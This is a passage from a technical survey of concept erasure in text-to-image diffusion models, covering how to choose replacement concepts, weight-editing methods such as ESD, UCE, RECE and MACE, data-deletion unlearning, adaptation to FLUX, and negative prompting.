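Pairing makes removal somewhat weaker but preservation much better. A language model wrote the contexts, and 20 sets of prompts per concept were enough for the fine-tuning methods. Very elaborate contexts made removal worse. Across five base methods and five kinds of target, the paired version did better in 37 of 50 comparisons and worse in 7. It did worse, for example, at removing Mario with UCE, a closed-form edit of cross-attention, where his resemblance rating rose from 21.8 to 26.6. Closed-form edits can't use the paired prompts directly, because removing a whole encoded prompt also removes the context. Pham and colleagues instead blend a trace of context (0.1%) into the vectors of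 the target's own words.

Example pictures can show what words fail to describe, and clips may be the only way to specify a voice without a name. But a picture of a gun also shows a shape and a setting that guns share with other things, so removing guns this way can damage those things too. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured this damage for Co-Erasing, an earlier method that uses reference pictures. After it removed guns, the preservation score for cameras fell from 92.5% to 39.7%, and the score for phones fell from 98.0% to 53.1%.

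Their own method, TICoE, specifies the target with both text and images. GPT-5 writes a bank of descriptions of the target. Each training step uses a random weighted average of the encoded descriptions, with positive weights that add up to one, so training covers the space between the descriptions but nothing outside it. Stable Diffusion itself generates the reference pictures, from the prompt "a photo of" plus the target's name. A small transformer then processes them at three resolutions to help separate the gun from things that look similar or appear nearby. With TICoE, cameras scored 92.1% and phones 95.9%, almost the same as before the edit. An automated search for adversarial prompts recovered guns in 2% of attempts, compared with 10% for Co-Erasing and 20% for ESD.

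The descriptions seem to matter more than the pictures for resisting attacks. The search succeeded 38% of the time without the prompt bank and 16% without the multi-resolution processing. These figures are noisy (the rate was 12% with a bank of 20 prompts and 20% with a bank of 40), so small differences between methods mean little. The recipe also needs a name to generate its pictures. For a private person whom the model can't draw by name, the owner would have to supply real photographs, and the gun experiment doesn't cover that case.

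A classifier judges the output, so it can in principle catch a target that turns up by chance under an innocent prompt. George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, use CLIP for this. For the cartoon character Pikachu, the score s(x) is the average similarity between picture x and a few short descriptions of him. A picture then receives the penalty

$$E(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s(x)\le\tau,\\ \lambda\left(e^{\alpha(s(x)-\tau)}-1\right) & \text{if } s(x)>\tau,\end{cases}$$

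where λ and α set how heavy and how steep it is. The threshold τ matters because nearly every picture resembles Pikachu a little. Without it, Pikachu disappeared from all test pictures, but the model drew related subjects correctly only 8% of the time and general subjects 49% of the time. With τ = 0.22, removal was 99% and the other two figures were 76% and 88%. George and colleagues built their forget set from 30 prompts about the target, though, so training would rarely come across a Pikachu who appeared under an unrelated prompt.

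The detection threshold can also change which method does better. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) used the detector NudeNet to count pictures with nudity at several confidence thresholds. At a threshold of 0.3, NudeNet found nudity in 5.06% of pictures after erasure with their method, AGE, and in 3.64% after erasure with AP. At 0.5, AGE did better, with 1.53% compared with 1.70% for AP.

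### Removing training items instead

Deleting training items is strict unlearning, which addresses a different complaint. It doesn't necessarily remove a concept, because a model can learn the same subject from other files, as the CommonCanvas example showed.

Zheng Dai and David Gifford of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) measured how much such deletions change. Retraining a generator for every deleted item would take far too much computation, so they built generators out of many small models, each trained on a different slice of the data. Switching off every small model trained on an item gives the generator that would have existed without it. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), the press release for their article in *Nature Communications*, describes 24 such ensembles, trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images. For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford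 looked for the single deletion that changed it most. That largest change shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law. At large scale, they could often delete any one image, or every image by one artist, and get the same picture as before. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, reproduces an example in which Dai and Gifford left out each of 744 artists in turn.

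To test whether the unusual design had caused the decline by itself, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 separate models the ordinary way at small scale, and the decline appeared there too. Withdrawing the files may therefore do little for an artist who wants a generator to stop imitating them. This is uncertain, because 160,000 pictures is a small number compared with the web collections behind commercial models. A prompt with the artist's name is also a special case, because deleting the pictures deletes the captions that linked the name to the style.

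### How the replacement affects other concepts

An edit that removes a concept by redirecting it needs a destination. It can be an empty prompt, a broader category, a sibling (another member of the same category) or random output. The label formula from the previous section helps to show why the choice matters to concepts that nobody asked to remove. Suppose the owner makes the smallest possible change to a matrix M that sends the target v_j to the replacement v_m:

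$$M' = M+\frac{M(v_m-v_j)\,v_j^\top}{v_j^\top v_j}.$$

The output for any other concept v_n then moves by

$$\frac{v_j^\top v_n}{v_j^\top v_j}\;M(v_m-v_j).$$

Removing a target concept also shifts other concepts, each by a fraction of the gap between the target and its replacement. The fraction is the overlap between the other concept and the target. The damage is greatest when a concept resembles the target and the replacement is far from the target.

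Take the removal of the English springer, a breed of spaniel, and describe each concept by five invented features: pet, dog, spaniel, springer and cat. The springer is (1,1,1,1,0), the Clumber spaniel (another breed) is (1,1,1,0,0), "dog" is (1,1,0,0,0) and "cat" is (1,0,0,0,1). The empty prompt is all zeros, and a church shares none of the springer's features. If M leaves every vector as it is, the outputs move by these distances:

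| Replacement | Springer | Clumber spaniel | "Dog" | Church |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumber spaniel | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "dog" | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.71 | 0 |
| "cat" | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| empty prompt | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

A synonym such as "springer spaniel" would have nearly the same vector as the target, so hardly anything would move, including the springer.

Bui and colleagues measured a similar pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.4, even though real networks are not linear and real methods usually add a term to protect other concepts. They took 25 objects in five groups (dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment) and generated 500 pictures of each before and after every removal. When they mapped the English springer to the empty prompt, the classifier no longer found it in any picture. It also found the other four dog breeds much less often, while results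 for most objects outside the group barely changed. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells), whose results got worse whichever object was removed. The original model drew these two correctly only about 60% of the time.

Bui and colleagues then tried seven replacements for one target in each group. Synonyms did the least damage but also removed the least. Unrelated objects were about as harmful as the empty prompt. A broader term like "dog" still hurt the other breeds, and in three of the other groups the broader term also removed the target slightly less well. Siblings, such as a Clumber spaniel for the springer or a moving van for a garbage truck, preserved the most in all five groups. By this evidence, "cat" would probably be a poor replacement for a springer, with effects closer to those of the empty prompt than to those of another spaniel. The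 pattern also held in Stable Diffusion 2.1, though that model is still a U-Net with cross-attention.

Even the right sibling concept can cause harm. When the concept being removed is a real person, its natural sibling is another real person, who may also not want to appear in the pictures. Random output avoids this problem, and Lee, Kim and Hwang used it in their edit of CLIP's text encoder. Some researchers also use random voices.

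### Letting the training choose

For long lists of targets, Bui and colleagues automated the choice. Their method AGE looks for the replacement c_t that makes the loss as large as possible, while the training of the weights makes it as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta'}\;\max_{c_t}\;\lVert\varepsilon'(c_e)-\varepsilon(c_t)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert\varepsilon'(c_t)-\varepsilon(c_t)\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is small for synonyms of the target, so maximising it steers the search away from them. The second term is large for concepts that the edit is disturbing, which tend to be closely related to the target. Once the search finds such a concept, training redirects the target to it and repairs the damage to it. The replacement can be a weighted mixture of concepts, which lets the search use gradients. To save computation, the search covers only the 100 candidates closest to the target.

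Bui and colleagues removed five of ten object classes at a time. AGE kept the other five recognisable in 95.6% of pictures, compared with 97.6% for the unedited model, 79.9% for AP and 49.5% for UCE. Its removal rate was 95.7%, slightly below AP's 96.1% and UCE's 100%.

The owner still has to supply the candidates, and the choice greatly affects removal. Removal was 93.5% with the thousand class names of ImageNet, a standard image collection, but 41.8% with a list that ChatGPT wrote, because that list included near-synonyms for "church" like "chapel" and "shrine". AGE's advantage in preservation also doesn't extend to every kind of target. When Pham and colleagues removed ten celebrities with five methods, AGE had the worst preservation, with a rating of 7.0 out of 100 compared with 31.7 for ESD.

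### Choosing a sibling before the edit

SELECT picks the replacement first and then passes it to an existing editing method. Zhang and colleagues look for sibling concepts, which belong to the same parent category as the target but lack its defining features. They use a language model to propose candidates and two scores to narrow them down.

One score measures how closely a candidate shares the target's associations. BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, completes sentences like "A key visual cue of {x} is [MASK]", and S(x) is the average probability it gives to words linked to the target when the concept is x. Candidate a gets the ratio S(a)/S(target). A lower ratio is better, because a replacement with the same associations might bring the target back. The other score measures how well the candidate fits in the target's place. It divides a language model's perplexity (how poorly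 it predicts a text) for the original prompt by its perplexity with the candidate swapped in, and averages this ratio over prompts. The candidate with the highest score becomes the replacement, and the runners-up go on a list of concepts for the editing method to protect.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on nine objects with SPEED, a closed-form edit. The fixed word was one such as "sky" or "ground". The table shows how often CLIP still recognised the target object in pictures generated from that object's name.

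| Target | Empty prompt | Fixed word | SELECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 97.5% | 74.5% | 3.0% |
| Corgi | 17.5% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Average of nine objects | 45.9% | 35.6% | 0.5% |

Neighbouring concepts did about equally well in all three versions, averaging 91% to 93%. Bui and colleagues, by contrast, found that the empty prompt removed the target completely and harmed its neighbours. The editing method probably explains the difference, since SPEED is designed to protect other concepts and may remove the target less thoroughly as a result. A replacement that works badly with one method can therefore work with another. Only the sibling version had a protected list, so part of the sibling's result in the table comes from that list.

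In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared five kinds of replacement for ten targets, keeping everything else fixed. Replacements that overlapped with the target removed it least, and distant ones did the most damage. Siblings had the best average on a score the team designed to balance removal against damage.

They also looked into why "dog" is so much more sensitive than "corgi". They copied the 16 cross-attention layers of an edited model into the original model, one at a time, to see which of them suppressed the target. A few layers accounted for most of the suppression of "corgi", while for "dog" it was spread over more of them. Across about 300 concepts, there tended to be more failures under different replacements when the suppression was spread over more layers. This is a correlation, and it comes from one editing method on one model.

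For nudity, the siblings were descriptions such as "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves". On a standard set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, NudeNet detected 647 exposed body parts with the original model. After removal with SPEED, it detected 265 with the empty prompt as replacement, 75 with "a person wearing clothes" and 15 with SELECT. However, SELECT's more specific replacement made ordinary pictures match their captions less well than "a person wearing clothes" did (a CLIP score of 28.3 against 30.3). SELECT also handles each target separately, so if an owner removes a hundred celebrities, the best sibling for one may be another name on the list.

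### Replacing a distribution

George and colleagues do without a named replacement. Their ideal is the retrained model of strict unlearning, which they call the retain-only model. As a cheaper substitute, TILDE aims for the distribution that stays as close as possible to the original while keeping the average penalty E(x) below a limit. If p is the original distribution for prompt y, the solution is

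$$p^*(x\mid y)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}}{Z(y)},$$

where β depends on how strict the limit is and Z(y) makes the probabilities add up to one. Pictures without the target have E(x) = 0, so they keep their proportions to one another.

Suppose that the prompt "a spaniel in a park" gives 40% English springers, 30% Clumber spaniels and 30% cocker spaniels, and that the penalty multiplies the weight of each springer picture by e⁻⁶, about 0.0025. Springers drop to under 0.2%, and the other two breeds make up almost exactly half each. For the prompt "an English springer", suppose that 98% of the original pictures show one. The same penalty leaves about 11% springers, and the other 89% are pictures of the kind that used to be rare mistakes. Removing a target from its own prompt therefore takes a much heavier penalty than removing it from other prompts.

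TILDE learns this distribution by training a small add-on to the weights that corrects each denoising step. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it removed objects in 97% of pictures and kept related subjects correct in 72%. Concept Ablation, which uses a fixed replacement, kept 91% of related subjects but removed only 61% of the targets. For characters, TILDE did better on both measures, with 99% removal and 64% preservation against 97% and 59%. For artistic styles, George and colleagues also estimated how far the edited models were from a retain-only model, on a scale where zero means identical. UCE, a much simpler edit, came almost as close as TILDE, scoring 138 to TILDE's 130.

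The retain-only ideal depends on what counts as unwanted data. George and colleagues assume that a concept is absent from a model that was never trained on it. This is reasonable if the owner removes every picture of Pikachu, whoever made it. If the owner removes only one artist's files, Dai and Gifford's results suggest that a perfect retain-only model might still produce pictures very similar to the removed ones. The formula for p* avoids this problem because its penalty applies to a picture's content, regardless of where the model learned it.

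### Who decides, and what a request must specify

George and colleagues list the grounds for demanding a removal: the right to erasure in the EU's data protection law, copyright, trademarks, a person's identity, and safety. The demand may therefore come from a private person, a company or a regulator. But in most cases only the model's owner can carry it out, and the owner chooses the words, the threshold and the replacement. A request to "remove the English springer" specifies none of these, so two owners could both comply and get very different results.

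A testable request has to say what counts as the target, which is easy to get wrong. Bui and colleagues collected synonyms for the English springer and kept those whose pictures the classifier labelled as springers often enough. "Welsh springer spaniel" and "English cocker spaniel" passed, though both are separate breeds. An owner who removed the English springer but kept the Welsh one would therefore score worse on that test.

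The request also has to name a detector that can tell the target from its replacement. The classifier had "Clumber spaniel" among its ten best guesses for 315 of 500 pictures of English springers from the original model. If the owner replaces springers with Clumber spaniels, a test that looks at several guesses may report springers that aren't there. A test that counts only the best guess more often misses springers that the model still generates.

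The request should then list the prompts, including synonyms, descriptions that avoid the name, and neighbouring concepts that the model must keep, each with a permitted failure rate. It should also specify the starting noise. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) shows that a test with fixed noise can miss failures, because some starting points bring back a concept that others don't. For the springer, a usable request might require 500 pictures for each of ten prompts, made from fresh random noise. Springers could appear in at most 1% of the pictures, as judged by a named classifier and a sample of human checks, and Clumber and Welsh springer spaniels would have to stay within three percentage points of their old scores.

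## Changing the weights of image models

Changing the weights comes after choosing a target, a replacement and a test. Researchers developed the main methods in 2023 and 2024, nearly always on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so most of the scores below are dated. Researchers still compare new work against these methods, however. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), for example, includes two of the oldest, ESD and Concept Ablation, among its baselines.

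### Training the denoiser toward a different prediction

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) removes a concept from a model using only the concept's name. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* to avoid the computation that retraining requires. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data without explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours, and the model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on 4,703 risky prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

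ESD starts from the distribution that the owner would like to have:

$$P'(x)\propto\frac{P(x)}{P(c\mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

Here P(c|x) is the probability that picture x shows the target c, and η sets the strength of removal. By Bayes' rule, P(c|x) is proportional to P(x|c)/P(x). Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

$$\nabla\log P'(x)=\nabla\log P(x)-\eta\,[\nabla\log P(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P(x)].$$

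A diffusion model's noise prediction is a rescaled version of such a gradient. For the target prompt, the edited model should therefore predict

$$\varepsilon'(x_t,c)\leftarrow\varepsilon(x_t)-\eta\,[\varepsilon(x_t,c)-\varepsilon(x_t)].$$

The bracketed term is the same as in classifier-free guidance, but it is subtracted instead of added. Suppose that at one point in the image the original model predicts 2 for the empty prompt and 5 for "Van Gogh". With η = 1, the edited model learns to predict 2 − (5 − 2) = −1 for "Van Gogh". As long as its prediction for the empty prompt stays at 2, raising the guidance strength moves the picture further from Van Gogh.

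Training takes 1,000 steps. In each step, the edited model partly denoises an image for the target prompt. A frozen copy of the original then predicts the noise with and without the prompt, and the optimiser adjusts the edited model to predict the combination above. The loss has no term to protect other concepts, so the owner controls side effects mainly by choosing which weights to train. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and acts mostly when the prompt names the target, which suits artists' styles. ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net and suits nudity, which often appears even when the prompt doesn't mention it. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to remove Van Gogh's style, other artists' styles also lost some of their features.

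ESD pushes the model away from the target but doesn't let the owner say what should appear instead. Concept Ablation does. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, call the replacement an anchor. To turn Grumpy Cat into an ordinary cat, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats and generated 1,000 pictures from them. They then put "Grumpy Cat" in place of "cat" in each prompt. With c for the cat prompt, c* for the altered one and x_t for a cat picture with noise added, training minimises

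$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_t\,\lVert \mathrm{sg}[\varepsilon'(x_t,c)]-\varepsilon'(x_t,c^*)\rVert\big],$$

where w_t is a weight for the noise level and "sg" means that the optimiser treats the first prediction as fixed. Using the edited model's own prediction for "cat" saves keeping a second large network in memory. It works only if "cat" itself stays put, so an ordinary denoising loss on the cat pictures holds it in place. One concept took about five minutes. Kumari and colleagues also tried training only the text embeddings, but then a small spelling mistake in the prompt could bring Grumpy Cat back. Training the cross-attention matrices was more robust.

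ESD and Concept Ablation are closely related. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, use a training target that covers both:

$$\varepsilon'(x_t,c)\leftarrow\varepsilon(x_t,\hat c)-\eta\,[\varepsilon(x_t,c)-\varepsilon(x_t,\hat c)].$$

If the replacement ĉ is the empty prompt, this is ESD. If η = 0, it is the basic form of Concept Ablation, except that the noisy images come from a different source. An owner can also choose a named replacement and still push the model away from the target.

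### Restricting the change

Both methods can damage other concepts, and one remedy is to change fewer weights. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) selects weights by computing the gradient of the ordinary training loss on examples of the target, which measures how strongly each weight affects that loss. Only weights with a gradient above the median may change. Training then brings the model's predictions for the target's prompt close to its predictions for some other prompt, while a second loss term maintains performance on examples of everything else. The owner therefore needs pictures of both the target and other concepts.

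The choice of weights matters. When Fan and colleagues used a random half instead, the pictures came out noisy or degraded. With SalUn's mask, they removed ten objects one at a time, and a classifier failed to find the object in 99.8% of pictures, compared with 99.4% for ESD. Other objects also changed slightly less than with ESD. SalUn works on image classifiers too. When it was used to make a classifier forget a random tenth of the data, the results were within about one percentage point of retraining, averaged over four measures. The mask doesn't require prompts or cross-attention, so in principle the procedure suits any network that can be trained by gradient descent.

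Lyu and colleagues leave all the original weights alone and add a small adapter, which they call SPM. At each chosen layer, the output changes from Wx to

$$y=Wx+(r^\top x)\,s,$$

with two trained vectors r and s. The first detects the target and the second supplies the correction. This is the same as replacing W with W + srᵀ, a rank-one change like the exact formula for class labels, except that training has to find the two vectors. To protect other concepts, SPM samples random points in the space of encoded prompts and penalises any change there. It samples distant points more often than near ones, which leaves synonyms of the target free to change.

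SPM also has a gate that multiplies the correction by a number γ for each prompt. This number is the larger of two scores: the CLIP similarity between prompt and target, and the share of the target's word pieces that occur in the prompt. For "Van Gogh" and a long description of a night sky in his style, the similarity is only 0.46, but both words occur, so the adapter works at full strength. An owner can fold srᵀ permanently into W only without the gate, because a fixed matrix can't adjust the correction for each prompt. With the gate, SPM is extra code that a recipient can leave out, much like inference-time removal.

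Adapters trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 also worked, in sample pictures, on version 1.5 and three popular community variants. An adapter takes 1.2 GPU-hours per concept, however many models use it. By the same accounting, ESD takes 0.7 hours and Concept Ablation 0.4 hours per concept for each model. SPM therefore takes less compute than ESD for two or more models, and less than Concept Ablation for four or more. But adapters transfer only between models with the same layers, because the lengths of r and s must match those layers.

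### The closed-form edit

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) involves no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit the matrices W_K and W_V, which turn the encoded prompt into keys and values. Let W₀ be one of these matrices before the edit. The owner makes a list E of target vectors c_i, each with a replacement ĉ_i, and a list P of vectors c_j to preserve. The new matrix W should minimise

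$$\sum_{i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W_0\hat c_i\rVert^2+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_0c_j\rVert^2 .$$

This is a least-squares problem. A term of the form ‖Wc − t‖² has the derivative 2(Wc − t)cᵀ with respect to W. Setting the sum of the derivatives to zero and moving everything with W to the left gives

$$W\underbrace{\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^\top+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^\top\Big)}_{B}=\underbrace{W_0\Big(\sum_{E}\hat c_ic_i^\top+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^\top\Big)}_{A},\qquad W=AB^{-1}.$$

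The objective is convex, so this is the global minimum. B has an inverse only if the listed vectors span the whole space of encoded words, which has 768 dimensions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. To guarantee this, Gandikota and colleagues add the 768 coordinate axes to P. If P contains only the axes, suitably scaled, the formula reduces to TIME, an earlier method for changing a model's default assumptions (for example, that roses are red). If P stands for the model's whole vocabulary, the formula reduces to MEMIT, which edits facts in language models, so the algebra is not specific to images.

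UCE and Kong and Chaudhuri's distillation came out within a few months of each other as unrelated methods, yet they share an objective. Suppose that the conditioning network is linear, so that H(c) = W₀c and H′(c) = Wc, that the distance is squared, and that the averages run over the lists P and E. The distillation loss becomes

$$L=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{P}\lVert Wc_j-W_0c_j\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{|E|}\sum_{E}\lVert Wc_i-W_0\hat c_i\rVert^2 .$$

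For λ = |E|/|P|, this is UCE's objective divided by |P|, so the same matrix minimizes both. For any other λ, multiplying the E terms in A and B by λ|P|/|E| gives the exact solution. If B is invertible, distilling a single linear layer to convergence gives UCE's matrix. In effect, UCE treats each key or value matrix as its own small conditioning network, similar to the 30 in DiffWave.

### A case with three concepts

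The matrix from the class-label example serves again:

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The owner redirects c₁ = (1, 0) to c₂ = (1, 1) and wants to preserve c₂. With just these two vectors, UCE gives exactly the matrix M′ found earlier, and the loss is zero. Now add a third concept, c₃ = (0, 1), to the preserved list. Then

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}8&5\\4&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=AB^{-1}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}11&2\\4&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

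| Concept | Old signal | Wanted | Obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ (target) | (3, 0) | (4, 2) | (3.67, 1.33) |
| c₂ (replacement) | (4, 2) | (4, 2) | (4.33, 2.67) |
| c₃ (bystander) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (0.67, 1.33) |

No linear map can meet all three requirements. Because c₂ = c₁ + c₃, a linear map must give c₂ the sum of the other two signals, which is (5, 4), but the required signal is (4, 2). Least squares splits the mismatch of (1, 2) equally among the three concepts. If the target concept has three times the weight of each other concept, its share falls to one seventh, and the other two get three sevenths each.

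Such conflicts add up with hundreds of targets. Gandikota and colleagues removed up to 1,000 artists from a list of 1,000 and preserved the rest of the list each time. After 100 removals, FID on ordinary captions was 15.1, close to the original model's 14.5. After 500, it was 72.4, and the pictures no longer matched their captions well. The size of the preserved list also matters. In a test that removed ten artists, keeping the remaining ones nearly unchanged required preserving about 500 artists.

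The formula can also adjust a concept without removing it. To make pictures of doctors more balanced by gender, the owner can redirect "doctor" to "doctor" plus a measured amount of "woman". With this method, the average deviation from an even split across 35 professions fell from 67% to 22%.

### Repeating the edit

In the example, the old signal for the target has not gone. The matrix W has an inverse, and the input (1, −1) produces exactly (3, 0). RECE, from Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, finds such inputs and removes them too. For a target c, it looks for the vector c′ that makes the edited matrices behave as the original ones did for c:

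$$\min_{c'}\;\sum_i\lVert W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert c'\rVert^2 .$$

The sum runs over all the key and value matrices, because a single c′ has to work for all of them. This is least squares again, with c′ as the unknown, so it has a formula as well:

$$c'=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{old}}\Big)c .$$

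RECE then applies UCE with c′ as the target, computes a new c′ from the updated matrices, and repeats. The penalty λ limits damage to unrelated concepts by keeping c′ short, since redirecting a zero vector would change nothing. When Gong and colleagues left out the penalty, the model generated images of unrelated concepts poorly.

RECE's edit for nudity ended after three rounds, because the next c′ no longer produced nude pictures and removing it would only have harmed the model. NudeNet found 646 exposed body parts in pictures from the original model, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. RECE cut female parts from 204 to 8 but male parts only from 56 to 10, probably because "nudity" in Stable Diffusion mostly means women. Of the 90 exposed parts found in pictures made from that word alone, 89 were female. Repeating the edit therefore removes a concept more thoroughly but doesn't widen what the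 chosen word covers.

More recent work builds on the same objective. *Empty SPACE* (2026) applies the edit iteratively and returns a matrix with many zeros.

### One adapter for each of a hundred concepts

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, combine the formula with training. They start from the observation that editing only the target word leaves traces of it in the rest of the prompt, because the text encoder mixes information between words. When they replaced the encoding of "puppy" with that of the prompt's end marker, Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy.

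MACE therefore begins with a least-squares edit that maps the surrounding words' keys and values to those they would have if a general word such as "sky" replaced the target. For the target word itself, it trains a low-rank adapter that changes W_K and W_V, using 50 steps on eight generated pictures. A segmentation program marks where the object is, and training reduces the attention from this area to the target's words. Training focuses on the later denoising steps because the early ones only form a vague face, and changing them to remove Bill Clinton could also damage pictures of Bill Murray.

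Finally, MACE merges the adapters into one matrix. The merged matrix should give the same output for each target as that target's own adapter and leave preserved concepts alone. This is UCE's objective once more, with the adapters as teachers. In the main test, Lu and colleagues removed 100 celebrities and tried to keep 100 others:

| Version | Removed celebrities still recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
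|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| Edit of surrounding words only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| With adapters, merged by averaging | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| With adapters, merged by least squares | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| The same, with training on later steps | 4.3% | 84.6% |

Averaging removes almost everyone, including people who should stay. Least squares and the focus on later steps restore most of those people. But the combined score for removal and preservation fell as the number of celebrities removed rose from 10 to 100, so Lu and colleagues don't expect the method to reach thousands without changes. EMCID, a later two-stage method that Kim and Qi describe, combines distillation with closed-form updates and handles over 1,000 edits at once.

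MACE also did better than UCE at removing 100 artists, with an FID of 12.7 against 77.7. UCE's own paper reports an FID of 15.1 for the same number of artists. The likely reason for the difference is the list of names to preserve, which had 900 names in UCE's own test and probably about 100 in MACE's.

### The methods compared

Gong and colleagues measured the times for ESD, Concept Ablation, UCE and RECE on one consumer graphics card. Their version of Concept Ablation trained the whole U-Net, which partly explains why it took much longer than five minutes. "Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models" estimates that Concept Ablation has a limit of about ten concepts, because the model deteriorated after 1,000 training steps and the recommended number is 100 steps per concept.

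| Method | Weights changed | Data needed | Compute | Concepts at once | Needs cross-attention? | Needs the empty-prompt prediction used in guidance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | cross-attention (x) or the rest of the U-Net (u) | target's name | 62 minutes | one | only ESD-x | yes |
| Concept Ablation | keys and values, text embedding, or whole U-Net | 200 prompts, 1,000 generated pictures | 23 minutes | about ten | no | no |
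| SalUn | the half with the largest gradients | pictures of the target and of other things | training, plus gradients for the mask | one in the tests | no | no |
| SPM | none; adds about 0.05% | names of target and replacement | 1.2 hours per concept on a data-centre card | up to 20 | no | only if the replacement is the empty prompt |
| MACE | keys and values | eight generated pictures per target, with outlines | 50 steps per concept, plus two formulas | 100 | yes | no |
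| UCE | keys and values (2.2% of the U-Net) | names | 1.2 seconds | about 100 | yes, or another linear layer for the prompt | no |
| RECE | the same as UCE | names | 3.4 seconds | one in the main tests | the same as UCE | no |

### Requirements that fail in a diffusion transformer

UCE, RECE, MACE and ESD-x all change layers through which the prompt enters the image network. *EraseAnything++* points out that FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers in either of its two kinds of block. Even where the text has its own key and value matrices, the text tokens depend on the image after the first block, so the formula has no fixed vector c_i. In single-stream blocks, an edit aimed at a word also changes how the model processes the image. According to *Z-Erase* (2026), even EraseAnything, a fine-tuning method made for FLUX, destroys the output of a purely single-stream model when applied without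 changes.

The formula needs only a linear layer whose only input is the prompt, so it does not require a U-Net. FLUX has such layers where the encoded prompt enters, before any joint attention. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) and *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) both apply the edit there. *FADE* (2026) uses nearly the same formula as UCE on the key and value matrices of a video diffusion transformer that still has cross-attention. MACE is harder to adapt to other architectures. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) rules it out for autoregressive models because MACE relies on the denoising schedule of a diffusion model.

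Researchers disagree about ESD. *Double Projections* describes it as incompatible with FLUX, because ESD works on predicted noise and FLUX predicts a velocity, the direction in which the image should move. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) likewise calls it "fundamentally incompatible" with Stable Diffusion 3. The mathematics doesn't support so strong a claim. In Stable Diffusion 3, a noisy image is x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, and the velocity is v = ε − x₀. Eliminating x₀ gives

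$$v=\frac{\varepsilon-x_t}{1-t}.$$

For a given noisy image, velocity and noise thus differ only by a shift and a scale. ESD's target combines two noise predictions with weights 1 + η and −η. These weights add up to one, so the shift carries over unchanged and the same combination of velocities is the right target. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) reports that EraseAnything uses this version of the ESD loss. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) trains both kinds of model with one objective and changes only the formula for a single denoising step. The original ESD code fails on velocity models but can be rewritten for them.

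Concept Ablation, SalUn and SPM aren't defined in terms of cross-attention, but someone still has to choose which layers to train. When Lee and colleagues moved ESD and Concept Ablation to FLUX, they took the list of layers from EraseAnything. SPM's ready-made adapters don't fit FLUX because its layers have different sizes, so the model's owner would have to train new ones.

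## Suppressing a concept while the model generates

Inference-time methods correct the network's noise prediction, the encoded prompt it receives, or the value vectors in its attention layers, without changing the weights.

### Correcting the noise prediction

A negative prompt is a description of what the picture should not contain. The sampler puts it where classifier-free guidance normally has the empty prompt. With c for the user's prompt and n for the negative one, the prediction becomes

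$$\tilde\varepsilon=(1+w)\,\varepsilon(z,c)-w\,\varepsilon(z,n)=\varepsilon(z,c)+w\,[\varepsilon(z,c)-\varepsilon(z,n)].$$

*VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) points out that negative prompting combines two predictions rather than subtracting words. If a user asks for the cartoon dog Snoopy and the operator's negative prompt is also "Snoopy", the two predictions are the same, so the bracket is zero, leaving the model's ordinary prediction for Snoopy without guidance. A negative prompt is therefore a weak defence against a request that names the concept directly.

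A negative prompt also takes effect later than an ordinary one. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, tracked the attention maps of Stable Diffusion 2 over 30 denoising steps. Attention for "glasses" settled on a woman's face within four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but not until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt. The model computes the two predictions separately, so the negative prompt's attention can't settle on the face until the ordinary prompt has produced one. Over ten pairs of prompts, the influence of negative nouns peaked around step 5, and that of adjectives levelled off around step 10.

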